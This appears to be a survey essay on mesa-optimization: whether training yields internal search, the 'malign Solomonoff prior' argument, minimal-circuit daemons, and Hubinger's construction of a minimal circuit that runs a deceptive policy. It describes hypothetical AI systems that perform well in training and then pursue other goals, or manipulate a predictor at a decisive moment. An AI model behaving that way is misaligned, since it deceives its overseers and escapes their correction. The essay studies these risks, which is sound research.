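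The bound does not include the length of the answer. If V tests whether a string is a prime number with 1,000 binary digits, the answer is 1,000 bits long, but a few lines of code will find it. This program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition because it goes through candidates and selects one by a criterion it contains. It becomes a policy if V reads the situation as well as the candidate. The same number of bits then produces an acceptable answer to every situation, while a table of answers grows with each new situation.

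The bound does not show that the *shortest* program is a search, since some direct method may be shorter. It also limits the argument, because if every acceptable answer has a complexity of at least 10,000 bits, the checker V must be nearly 10,000 bits long. Checkmate is easy to define, so a short checker can lead to complicated play, but a checker for good medical advice may need almost as much stored knowledge as a program that gives the advice.

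### One maze and many

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the pull toward short programs with the task of finding a path through a maze. For a long enough maze, they argue, a list of all the turns takes more bits than a general procedure for finding paths. An outer search that selects for short programs might then return a program that solves all mazes, even though training contained only one.

They give no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose the route through a maze passes 200 junctions, each with two ways forward, and the correct turns follow no pattern. Storing the route takes one bit per junction, or 200 bits. Suppose also that the shortest program that can solve any maze takes 1,000 bits. For one maze, storing the route is shorter. For five such mazes, the two methods take the same number of bits, and for six, the solver is shorter because storing the routes takes 1,200 bits. (This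 ignores the few bits needed to tell the stored mazes apart.) The solver can be shorter even without a variety of mazes, since storing the route through a single maze with 2,000 junctions takes 2,000 bits.

For a solver to be shorter than a stored route, the maze usually has to be available as input. A program that cannot read the maze must contain a map of it, and a map recording which way is open at each of 200 junctions takes 200 bits. With the solver, the total is 1,200 bits, compared with 200 for the route alone. Adding more mazes doesn't close the gap, because each needs its own map. The exception is a maze with a short description. If a 100-bit rule generates the 2,000-junction maze, the rule and solver together take 1,100 bits, which is less than the 2,000 bits needed to store the route. Chess also has a short description. Its rules fit on a page, so a program can contain the whole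 game and work out the replies.

### Charging for run time

The argument so far ignores how long the program takes to run. The crudest 1,000-bit solver tries all 2²⁰⁰ sequences of turns, about 10⁶⁰ of them. A computer that checked a billion billion routes per second would need about 10⁴² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. This is not very practical, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) remarks of a very short program that runs for a million years.

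The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for time as well as length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of run time), over all programs that print x.

Doubling the run time adds as much to Kt as one more bit of program. An outer search that tries programs in order of length goes through about 2ᴸ of them to cover those of L bits. Running each for t steps takes 2ᴸ × t steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ t. Lu and Oliveira describe how Levin used this to turn a bound on Kt into an algorithm. If a prime has a Kt of λ, trying out short programs will find a prime of that size in roughly 2^λ steps.

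On a single maze, brute force now saves no bits over storing the route. Its run time alone adds 200 bits, as many as the route takes to store, and the length of the program adds more. The Levin cost of any string also has a ceiling, because a program can contain the string itself. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives this ceiling as the string's length plus the logarithm of that length, plus a constant.

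The saving returns when a program has to solve many mazes. Solving 100 mazes takes 100 times as long as solving one, which adds only 7 bits to the logarithm of the run time. The table compares the Levin costs of three programs, including a guided solver that backs out of each dead end and never again tries a route that enters it. Suppose this solver is 1,200 bits long and takes about 1,000 steps on a maze with 200 junctions, or 10,000 steps on one with 2,000. For simplicity, printing a stored route counts as one step, and so does checking a route by brute force.

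| Task | Stored routes | Brute force | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 maze, 200 junctions | 200 | 1,200 | 1,210 |
| 6 mazes, 200 junctions | 1,203 | 1,203 | 1,213 |
| 7 mazes, 200 junctions | 1,403 | 1,203 | 1,213 |
| 100 mazes, 200 junctions | 20,007 | 1,207 | 1,217 |
| 1 maze, 2,000 junctions | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,213 |

Counting run time delays brute force's advantage by only one maze, from the sixth to the seventh. In the rows for 200 junctions, brute force comes out slightly ahead of the guided solver, although no computer could finish running it. Levin's measure therefore gives run time too little weight to describe a program that must answer in a reasonable time.

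*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines a stricter measure, the best compression possible when decompression has to finish within a set time. With a limit of a million steps per maze, brute force stops working at about 20 junctions. Only storage and guided search remain, and the guided solver is the shorter of the two from the seventh maze on. A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers has a hard limit of this kind.

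Guided search depends on some structure in the problem that rules out many candidates at once. A dead end in a maze does this, but a combination lock that only opens or stays shut does not. For problems in between, it can be hard to know how much guidance is possible. The logic puzzle 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with n, but in October 2026 Anthropic published a method whose run time grows more slowly, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. This kind of saving may be out of reach in practice. OpenAI announced its own 3-SAT algorithm that month, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

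Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on program length to favour optimizers and a penalty on run time to disfavour them, because the outer search would work out heuristics in advance instead. The table supports the second expectation when there are few instances. When there are many, a logarithmic penalty on run time hardly matters, but a hard time limit still excludes every search that exceeds it.

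### Does training favour simple functions?

The maze calculations assume an outer search that minimizes program length, but gradient descent minimizes errors. A hundred stored routes take 20,000 bits, and a modern network with a billion parameters could hold them many times over. If training favours short programs, the preference must come from a bias in how it selects among the many parameter settings that fit the data.

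Much of the evidence for such a bias comes from small networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. A list of 128 bits, one for each possible input, describes everything such a network does, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists. They set the parameters at random 100 million times and measured the complexity of each resulting list by how far a standard compression method could shorten it. The probability of a list fell exponentially with its complexity.

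They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training half perfectly, and nearly all of them do no better than chance on the other half. The networks still did well when the target was simple. To check that the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting one type of network with larger random parameters. These networks did much worse on simple targets. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets.

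The weakened networks still strongly favoured simplicity, with their simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias wasn't enough, because the number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity, and each function's probability has to fall just as fast to offset that growth. A mild preference for short programs would therefore give the argument little support, since the long programs that fit the training data vastly outnumber the short ones.

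In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a sum much like the one for the mazes. Each candidate solution's total is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus more bits for every training example it predicts imperfectly. A short solution has the lowest total when there are few examples, but a longer, more accurate one has a lower total once there are enough. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer. Colour was a simpler clue than shape but a less reliable one. As the amount of data grew, the networks moved through the same solutions as an ideal compressor.

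This supports a trade-off between length and accuracy, as does the complexity penalty in the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to in-context learning. But Marty and colleagues measure description length relative to the learner, whose design may already give some solutions short descriptions. A solution that is short for an image network may be long in an ordinary programming language, and vice versa.

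The choice of activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each artificial neuron, can also strengthen or weaken the bias, according to the literature review in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026). *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks whose designers chose activations that produce a bias toward complexity instead.

### Simple behaviour and short programs

Mingard and colleagues measured the simplicity of the outputs with a compression method that shortens a list by finding stretches that repeat. This method would fail to compress the digits of pi, although a short program can print them. The responses of a search procedure are probably more like the digits of pi than a repeating pattern, because a small change in the situation can completely change the best answer. For example, closing one passage in a maze may alter every later turn. A network biased toward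 repetitive outputs could therefore be biased against the short program that the argument is about.

Findings on transformers are similar. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* reviews several studies in which transformers favour low-sensitivity functions, meaning those whose output seldom changes when one part of the input changes. Parity, or whether a string contains an even number of ones, takes a line or two of code, but changing any bit flips the answer. Transformers have difficulty learning such sensitive functions, and *Sometimes less is more* cites work that used this bias to construct data sets on which they fail.

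One result in the same review comes closer to supporting the argument. In a 2023 study of length generalization, transformers learned the shortest program that fit the training data, when programs were written in RASP, a language modelled on the operations of a transformer. But "shortest" here means shortest for a machine with a fixed number of layers, so a procedure that has to repeat a step hundreds of times is not short in such a language.

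Another approach starts from the size of the parameters, or weights, which weight decay keeps small. Two theoretical results connect small weights to a kind of simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly for as long as they need. For a function f of high complexity, the smallest total weight of such a network that computes it is proportional to

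K(f) / log₂ K(f).

Most of the information is in which weights are nonzero. Specifying the position of each takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of weights, hence the logarithm in the formula. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives roughly 50,000 units of weight. The formula does not include run time, so a slow search gets the same estimate as a fast one of the same length.

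Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, reaches a different measure for residual networks, which pass data once through a fixed stack of layers. A small value of a certain weighted sum of the network's parameters corresponds to a small circuit, up to roughly a squaring of the circuit's size. A circuit needs separate parts for each operation, so a loop that runs a million times must appear in the circuit a million times. Jacot notes that circuit size and program length differ as measures when run time far exceeds description length, and brute-force search is an extreme case.

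Pressure toward small weights could therefore favour a short search program in a looped network, even if it ran for a long time, but penalise every step of the search in a network without loops. Language models that write out their reasoning are closer to the looped kind. However, neither result establishes what training does. Musat's theorem is about the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not find, and an attempt to extend it to networks with randomly drawn weights mostly failed. Jacot's measure differs from the one that ordinary weight decay reduces.

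Good performance on new data also doesn't establish that networks learn short programs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that classical theory links good generalization to the simplicity of the whole class of models a method can return. Recent explanations instead apply the word "simplicity" to properties of the single trained model, such as small weights, without a theorem that connects those properties to generalization. Musat does prove a theorem of roughly this kind for looped networks, but its bound is informative only if the network's description is short compared with the number of training examples.

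A sorting experiment shows that different kinds of simplicity are only loosely related. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. All reached perfect accuracy in training, but they learned one of two solutions, depending on their random starting weights. The simpler solution did not need the second layer's attention step, which gathers information from elsewhere in the list. It failed on longer lists, and even on short lists of consecutive numbers, which had been rare in training. The other solution used both layers and sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

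A program that sorts any list is short, yet many of these networks learned a solution that used less of the network and worked only on typical lists. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer training to either solution by adjusting the scale of the starting weights in each layer. When the task was instead to find the smallest number, the simpler solution handled longer lists better. Neither result suggests a dependable pull toward the general program.

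### Short programs that do not search

Even an outer search with a strong preference for short programs might return something other than an optimizer. For example, keeping a hand on the left wall will get a person through a maze whose walls are all connected. This rule takes fewer bits than any solver in the table and doesn't compare routes. It would fail if the task required the shortest path or if the walls formed separate islands, so whether it beats a program that searches for routes depends on what the outer search scores.

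More often, a rule of thumb works at most junctions but not all. Suppose a 300-bit heuristic, such as preferring the passage that heads toward the exit, picks the correct turn at 90% of junctions. The program can store corrections for the rest. If the errors follow no pattern, an efficient code needs about 0.47 bits per junction, or 94 bits for a maze of 200 junctions. The heuristic and its corrections take 300 bits plus 94 per maze, which is shorter than both the stored routes and the 1,000-bit solver from the third maze to the seventh. If the heuristic is right 99% of the time, the corrections take only 16 bits per maze, and the solver becomes the shortest program at the forty-fourth maze.

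The corrections are necessary only if training penalizes the mistakes. If an occasional wrong turn lowers the score only slightly, the outer search can leave the corrections out and keep a 300-bit program that does well on any number of mazes. A hard limit on run time makes this more likely, since a rule of thumb usually runs faster than a search. The pull toward search is strongest when exceptions are frequent, mishandling each one is heavily penalized, and the program has time to look ahead.

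## Searches with unlimited computing power

A hard limit on run time excludes most kinds of internal search. Researchers first used the argument against alignment proposals in a setting without this limit. In that setting, an ideal outer search considers every possible program. Nobody could build this search, but it is easier to reason about than gradient descent, and some proposals for safe AI assumed something like it. If even the ideal search relies on programs that contain agents with their own goals, a closer approximation is not necessarily safer.

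### Solomonoff induction

The ideal search is usually Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting the next bit in a sequence. It works like this:

1. List every program that prints bits when it runs.
2. Give each program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Strike out every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, do the same for 1, and compare the totals.

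Suppose the data are 0101. An 8-bit program that prints only zeros starts with a large weight but is ruled out by the second bit. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. If these two were the only programs left, their weights would be in the ratio 16 to 1, and the method would give a probability of 16/17, or 94%, that the next bit is 0.

The starting weights make up the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a formal version that uses probabilistic predictors instead of programs with fixed outputs. This version guarantees that the predictions become accurate after enough observations if a computable process generates the data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out two difficulties. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, and no computer can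 calculate them, although computable approximations exist.

Solomonoff induction keeps a weighted mixture of programs, whereas gradient descent returns a single one. The shortest programs that fit the data have the most influence in the mixture, so the question is whether those programs are optimizers or contain them.

### Agents inside a short program

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the most heavily weighted programs in the Solomonoff prior would simulate worlds whose inhabitants deliberately choose the programs' predictions. Mark Xu reconstructs the argument with rough numbers in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

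Suppose a laboratory applies Solomonoff induction to data from a camera and relies on the predictions to make an important decision. A straightforward program that produces this data simulates our universe from its beginning and outputs what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also specify where and when to find the camera and how to turn its state into bits.

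Other short programs simulate other universes. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions between 6 and 96 bytes long, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life would fit in an 8-by-8 box, which takes 8 bytes, and that a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals would take 2 more. The whole program might be about 16 bytes long, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The estimate for the starting pattern is the least certain, because Xu extrapolates it from small patterns that only grow or copy themselves.

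Because run time is unlimited, the simulation can continue until intelligent life evolves and spreads. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple and conclude that anyone in another universe who uses Solomonoff induction will give weight to programs that simulate their world. If they care about other universes, they could try to influence one by working out what data a decision-maker there has probably seen, then arranging part of their own world so that a short program reading from it prints those data. This program would pass every check that the straightforward one passes. When the important decision comes, the inhabitants would switch to whatever prediction leads to the outcome they prefer.

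Xu argues that predicting accurately and then switching need not take a longer program than just predicting accurately. On this account, the program contains only the physics, a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. It needs no instruction to switch because the inhabitants think of the plan themselves.

Whether such a program outweighs the straightforward one depends on their total lengths. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same laws:

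straightforward program = laws + our starting conditions + pointer to the observer

manipulated program = laws + their starting conditions + pointer to their simulation of the observer

The inhabitants' technology adds nothing to the program's length, because it develops from the starting conditions. As an invented example, suppose that the laws take 400 bits and either set of starting conditions takes 100. The straightforward program needs another 300 bits to locate the camera, for a total of 800. The manipulated program needs 40 bits to specify a place that the inhabitants control and 200 to pick out the camera's data from all the data they might imitate, for a total of 740. It therefore gets 2⁶⁰ times the weight of the straightforward program. But if specifying a place they control takes 140 bits, the total is 840, and the straightforward program gets 2⁴⁰ times the weight of the manipulated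 one.

The inhabitants may need fewer bits to pick out the data because they ignore stars, dust clouds and cameras that no one relies on. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants' world, and that one decision in a thousand is worth influencing. Concentrating on those cases saves about 30 to 40 bits. That would decide the outcome if the totals were otherwise close, but nobody knows how close they are.

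Unlike a chess program, the simulated universe has no search procedure or criterion for a good position in its code. The 2019 definition applies to the whole returned program, so it isn't clear that a simulation of physics counts as an optimizer merely because optimizers live in it. This route to an optimizer also doesn't depend on varied tasks. The program has a large weight because it is short, fits the data and isn't penalized for its enormous run time. A hard time limit would exclude it, but Levin's measure might not, since a run of 10¹²⁰ steps adds only about 400 bits and the straightforward simulation gets a similar penalty.

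### Objections to the universal-prior argument

The inhabitants can't see which part of their world the program reads from. Many of the simplest places are also beyond their control, since a program that reads one cell from the first moment prints a lot before life evolves. Xu, citing Christiano, replies that the straightforward program has a similar problem, because it also has to start reading at a late time and an unremarkable place. The inhabitants can also write their data in many places at once. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that they can narrow down the likely places fairly well, which is what the 40 bits in the example stood for.

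Agents in different universes might also push the same decision in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that agents from one simple universe might dominate a given decision. If a hundred universes were equally simple, their agents could in effect take turns, with those in each universe trying to exert influence with a probability of 1%.

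The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe cannot calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use some practical substitute. But a practical method would favour fast programs, and simulating an entire universe to print a few bits is extremely slow. These agents could therefore influence only a prior that nobody uses.

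A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will weigh the advice without simulating the government. nostalgebraist had allowed that agents might understand a method well enough to steer it without being able to run it, but thought the argument depended on this possibility and its proponents had never established it. The commenter also conceded that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computation shouldn't have the problem, since no program inside it could predict better with the same amount of computation.

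A limit on total prediction error can still allow a single harmful mistake. In the comments under Wyeth's post, a reader proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction, restricted to programs below a set length and run time. Its total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most roughly the length of any good predictor it includes. Another reader objected that agents who predict correctly until one chosen moment stay well within this limit. In the invented example, the straightforward program is 800 bits long, so the guarantee allows 800 bits of error. If the manipulated program has 2⁶⁰ times as much weight as the straightforward one, its one false prediction adds only about 60 bits of error. That mistake eliminates the program, but by then the laboratory may have made an irreversible decision.

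Wyeth was sceptical of the argument at first, because if we probably live in a simulation, a good predictor ought to take this into account. Wyeth partly changed position because Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Before seeing any data, it has no more reason to expect observations from a robot's sensors than from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers would explain why the data come from a decision-maker, so it gains weight. But Wyeth notes that the universe also has to be simple, intelligence has to evolve in it early enough for the relevant moment to have a short description, and the inhabitants need plenty of spare computation and a strong desire to influence other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

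David Matolcsi drops the program lengths in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). In this version, people ask a superintelligent oracle whether they should go to war or give in to an alien civilization's demands. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take few resources to run, and that the simulators will make surrender appear to turn out well. It therefore predicts that people will approve of surrendering. Matolcsi thinks this version is easier to follow and that the Solomonoff version mostly adds confusion. His version isolates the worry about simulations, but it assumes a predictor that already reasons about its own situation. Showing that a search over programs would produce such a predictor still requires the program lengths.

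### Taylor on ideal agents

Jessica Taylor's first post on daemons, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), considers an agent that runs other agents for advice. The agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It could think about rockets directly, or it could simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that works but also carries robots that pursue the aliens' goals. Taylor finds this odd because the agent is doing all the computation itself, and she asks why it should learn more by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets.

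Taylor illustrates the aliens' advantage with a toy model. A design works only if a cryptographic hash function turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros, and the design's first bit determines whether it is treacherous. The agent can easily check a design but would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find one that works. The aliens already know working designs and send a treacherous one. The agent accepts this design because it cares more about getting a working rocket than avoiding treachery. If the agent could read everything the aliens had computed, it could ignore their message and choose a working design that isn't treacherous. Taylor concludes that an ideal agent should probably be able to use the aliens' results directly, since it produced them by running the simulation.

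In a follow-up, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017), Taylor doubts that this holds in general. An efficient agent may have to delegate to subagents that delegate in turn, and goals can become corrupted at every level. Such an agent would contain daemons and would use some of its resources to control them, much as a whale uses resources to resist cancer. This overhead could be large. If each of ten levels used 10% more resources for security, and these increases compounded, the total would be about 2.6 times as high.

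Taylor's more hopeful case depends on an agent that can understand what it is running. Solomonoff induction checks only whether a program's output matches the data, so it could not use what the simulated inhabitants know while ignoring what they want.

### The smallest circuit

Simulated universes can compete with more direct methods because the search does not penalize run time. Christiano's *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) considers a search that does penalize computation. It selects the smallest boolean circuit instead of the shortest program. A boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with no loops. Because every repetition of a step needs its own gates, a circuit that simulated a universe would be enormous.

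Christiano uses "daemon" to mean a program with goals of its own that predicts well because this currently serves them. He suspects that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a daemon. A daemon has to use some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well. As long as the answer is yes, replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit with the same output, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

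This argument removes only the reasoning about *whether* to solve the problem, so the circuit may still search for *how* to solve it. A circuit that solves a maze by comparing routes may have no unnecessary gates, and it would be an optimizer by the 2019 definition even though it is not a daemon in Christiano's sense.

The intuition is also hard to prove, because the gates that decide whether to predict well may not be separable from those that make the prediction. In an extreme case, cryptography could obfuscate the daemon so that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller circuit from it. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the natural proof, which shows how to turn any daemon into a smaller circuit, would not work.

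In the comments, Wei Dai described a case that the intuition misses. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but working out how each action affects one's descendants takes far more computation than a brain has. Wanting tasty food and allies is much cheaper. Under similar pressure, the smallest circuit might also pursue useful subgoals directly, and keep pursuing them in conditions where they no longer help. Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon:

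- An *upstream* daemon pursues something that leads to good performance in training, as eating leads to reproduction.
- A *downstream* daemon pursues something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and performs well in order to get it.

The inhabitants of the simulated universe are downstream daemons, since they predict accurately in order to gain influence later. Christiano's intuition applies only to daemons like these, whose reasoning includes an extra step that a smaller circuit could skip. An upstream daemon's goal is a shortcut, so penalizing computation might favour that kind of daemon. Christiano had usually considered upstream daemons much more likely but easier to deal with, and added that real cases could mix the two.

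Sometimes the task contains an agent. One commenter imagined training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. If this requires reproducing the opponent's reasoning, even the smallest circuit contains an adversary. The opponent could also imitate another agent during the training games, choosing a style to which the best response is easy to exploit in later games. Another commenter proposed the smallest circuit that reads a description of any computer and prints the first steps of its operation. If the described computer simulates a person, the circuit does too.

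Christiano had expected to need to assume that the problem is "generic" to exclude such cases. The circuit that simulates any computer is a particularly weak example of a returned optimizer, because the agent is part of the input. By contrast, the circuit that predicts an opponent may have the opponent's goals built into it, but it outputs only a prediction of what the opponent will do.

### A minimal circuit that learns

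Evan Hubinger tried to find a less contrived counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Hubinger calls a program deceptive if it can fail in a harmful way, for example by performing well during training and then pursuing something else. The construction assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score works by searching for a good policy and then running it. Each task might be to classify a picture using a set of labelled examples. The construction also assumes that the policy the circuit finds for at least one of the tasks is deceptive.

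Hubinger then combines the whole set into a single task. It begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and continues as that task until the end. For any circuit,

score on the combined task = average score on the original tasks.

The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore the same in both cases. That circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy on one of the original tasks, so it does the same when the combined task selects that one. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. The outer search keeps the circuit small, but the circuit's own search may not look for small or fast policies.

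The proof is correct, but the argument depends mostly on whether a suitable set of tasks exists. A commenter noted that one could replace deception with any other property, and that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. Hubinger argues that a table of stored solutions would probably be smallest when there are few tasks, but that a learning procedure would be smaller when there are many, just as a maze solver is shorter than a long list of stored routes.

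Another commenter expected the smallest circuit to leave out search for the same reason that it leaves out deception. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, whereas the smallest circuit would contain the direct solution. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, and doubted that anything could be faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a giant table would do worse, but still expected good heuristics to outperform learning. The argument as a whole faces the same uncertainty about whether a task has a direct method that takes less computation than search.

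Three months before Hubinger's post, *Risks from Learned Optimization* had put forward a broader conjecture, which it called speculative, that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the shallowest (the one with the fewest layers of gates) can be a mesa-optimizer. The conjecture extends the paper's expectation that a penalty on run time disfavours optimizers. If Hubinger's first assumption is true, the conjecture is false for the smallest circuit, because a circuit that searches for a good policy is a mesa-optimizer whether or not the policy is deceptive. Christiano later called Hubinger's post "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to the 2018 question, which concerned only daemons.

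The conjecture also looks doubtful for the shallowest circuit. Depth measures how long a computation takes, but not how many gates work side by side. A sufficiently wide circuit could test a billion candidates at once and pick the best in thirty rounds of pairwise comparison, so an exhaustive search can be fairly shallow. These arguments don't refute the conjecture. To do that, someone would have to show for a particular task that every circuit without a search is larger, or deeper, than one that searches.

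## Whether a realistic search can reach an optimizer

Solomonoff induction considers every program, and the smallest circuit for a problem exists no matter how hard it is to find. But gradient descent and natural selection move only by small changes, so they might never reach an optimizer even if it had the best score in the whole program space.

### What blocks the path

Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how hard it is for the outer search to find a given program. A step-by-step search can reach a program if some series of small changes leads to it and the score rises, at least approximately, with each change. They argue that the size of the drop in score the search can get past is likely to be critical, because a half-built search algorithm may not improve the score at all.

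As an invented example, suppose a program needs four parts to look ahead: one to list the possible moves, one to predict the position after each move, one to rate positions, and one to compare the ratings. A random change produces any given part once in a thousand tries. If each part raises the score by itself, the outer search can collect all four in a few thousand tries. If none of them helps until all four are present, the search has to produce all four at once, which takes about 10¹² tries. Gradient descent doesn't try changes at random, but it has no slope to follow where an incomplete set of parts doesn't raise the score.

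Chess is probably closer to the easy case. A program that only rates positions can already play passably by choosing the move that leads to the best-rated one. Considering the opponent's reply makes it stronger, and so does considering the move after that. In a long maze, however, a program that can look two junctions ahead does hardly better than one that guesses. The search may therefore reach a maze solver only if training includes some short mazes.

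A system can also develop some parts of an optimizer because they help with a different task. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that predicts people has to reason about how people choose, and could reuse the same machinery to make its own choices. In that case, the machinery would improve the system's score on prediction before the system used it to search.

### Features that help or hinder

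Model capacity is the range of programs that a network can represent. A larger range is more likely to include an optimizer. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect a tight limit on size to push the outer search toward compressed policies, such as optimizers, because the search has to get as much performance as it can from the space available. This pressure is weaker when the network is very large.

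The number of sequential steps per answer limits how far ahead a network can look. When the problem is a graph, a set of points joined by links, each added layer can roughly double that distance. If one layer records which points are a single step from each point, the next layer can join these records to cover two steps, and the one after that four. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten. This only works if the network has room for a record of every point. That is hard to meet in chess, where about 30 legal moves per position already give some 800,000 sequences of four moves.

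Memory between steps relaxes the limit further, since a network that can save intermediate results doesn't have to finish the search in one pass. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough for a complete depth-first search if the network writes down each point it visits. A depth-first search follows one path until it gets stuck, then goes back to the last point with an untried exit. Reasoning written out as text can serve as this kind of memory. A penalty on run time disfavors programs that search for a long time, but the effect is mild if the penalty is logarithmic, as in Levin's measure.

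If developers build a search into the system, the network gains less from learning one. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares two chess networks with and without the tree search they are normally used with. The table gives their strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player 200 points ahead scores about three-quarters of the available points.

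| Network | Plays its favourite move | Rates positions without a tree search | Uses 400 steps of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The gain from search can be much larger with a weaker network and a deeper search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports 1,658 Elo for a network playing without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

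A better network helps even when a program has built-in search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) added over 100 Elo to Leela by replacing the network inside its search. Training could still favour some internal look-ahead in such a network, and researchers have found signs of it in one of Leela's networks.

### Doing the work in advance

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce a fixed policy tuned in advance, rather than an optimizer, wherever training has far more computation than each run. Avoiding search saves no computation during gradient descent, since a pass through a given network takes the same amount of computation whatever the network computes. The pressure against search comes from developers, who pick a network small enough to run cheaply millions of times. Such a network can do little search in each run, while training has plenty of time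 to tune its responses.

Ruoss and colleagues tested the limits of this in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

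The program plays by rating every legal move and picking the one with the highest rating. Strictly, this makes it a very small optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it compares about 30 options by a criterion, though the programmers supplied the comparison. It does no explicit look-ahead.

The program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted only if every move was right. AlphaZero with its tree search solved 95.6%. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so a table of stored positions can't explain the result. Against bots, however, the program's rating was only 2,299, and Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move finished 412 points ahead of it in a tournament. A larger network might not close the gap, because going from 9 million parameters to 136 million added 234 points, but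 doubling the size after that added only 40.

The program also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all had a predicted chance of winning near 100%, it could switch between plans and fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish, an engine that uses search, choose among the network's top five moves in such positions, so the program had some help from search.

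Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, doubt that this play is "grandmaster level". The rating comes from online blitz, where ratings run well above those in face-to-face play, and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. They also note that all of the strong networks in this line of work learned by imitating a stronger but slower teacher, which in Ruoss's experiment was a chess engine that uses search. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn much of what a search produces, but not that gradient descent could have found the same policy without a search to copy.

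Teaching the network took 8,864 days of Stockfish's engine time, enough to choose about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each. The network saves engine time overall only if it plays more moves than that.

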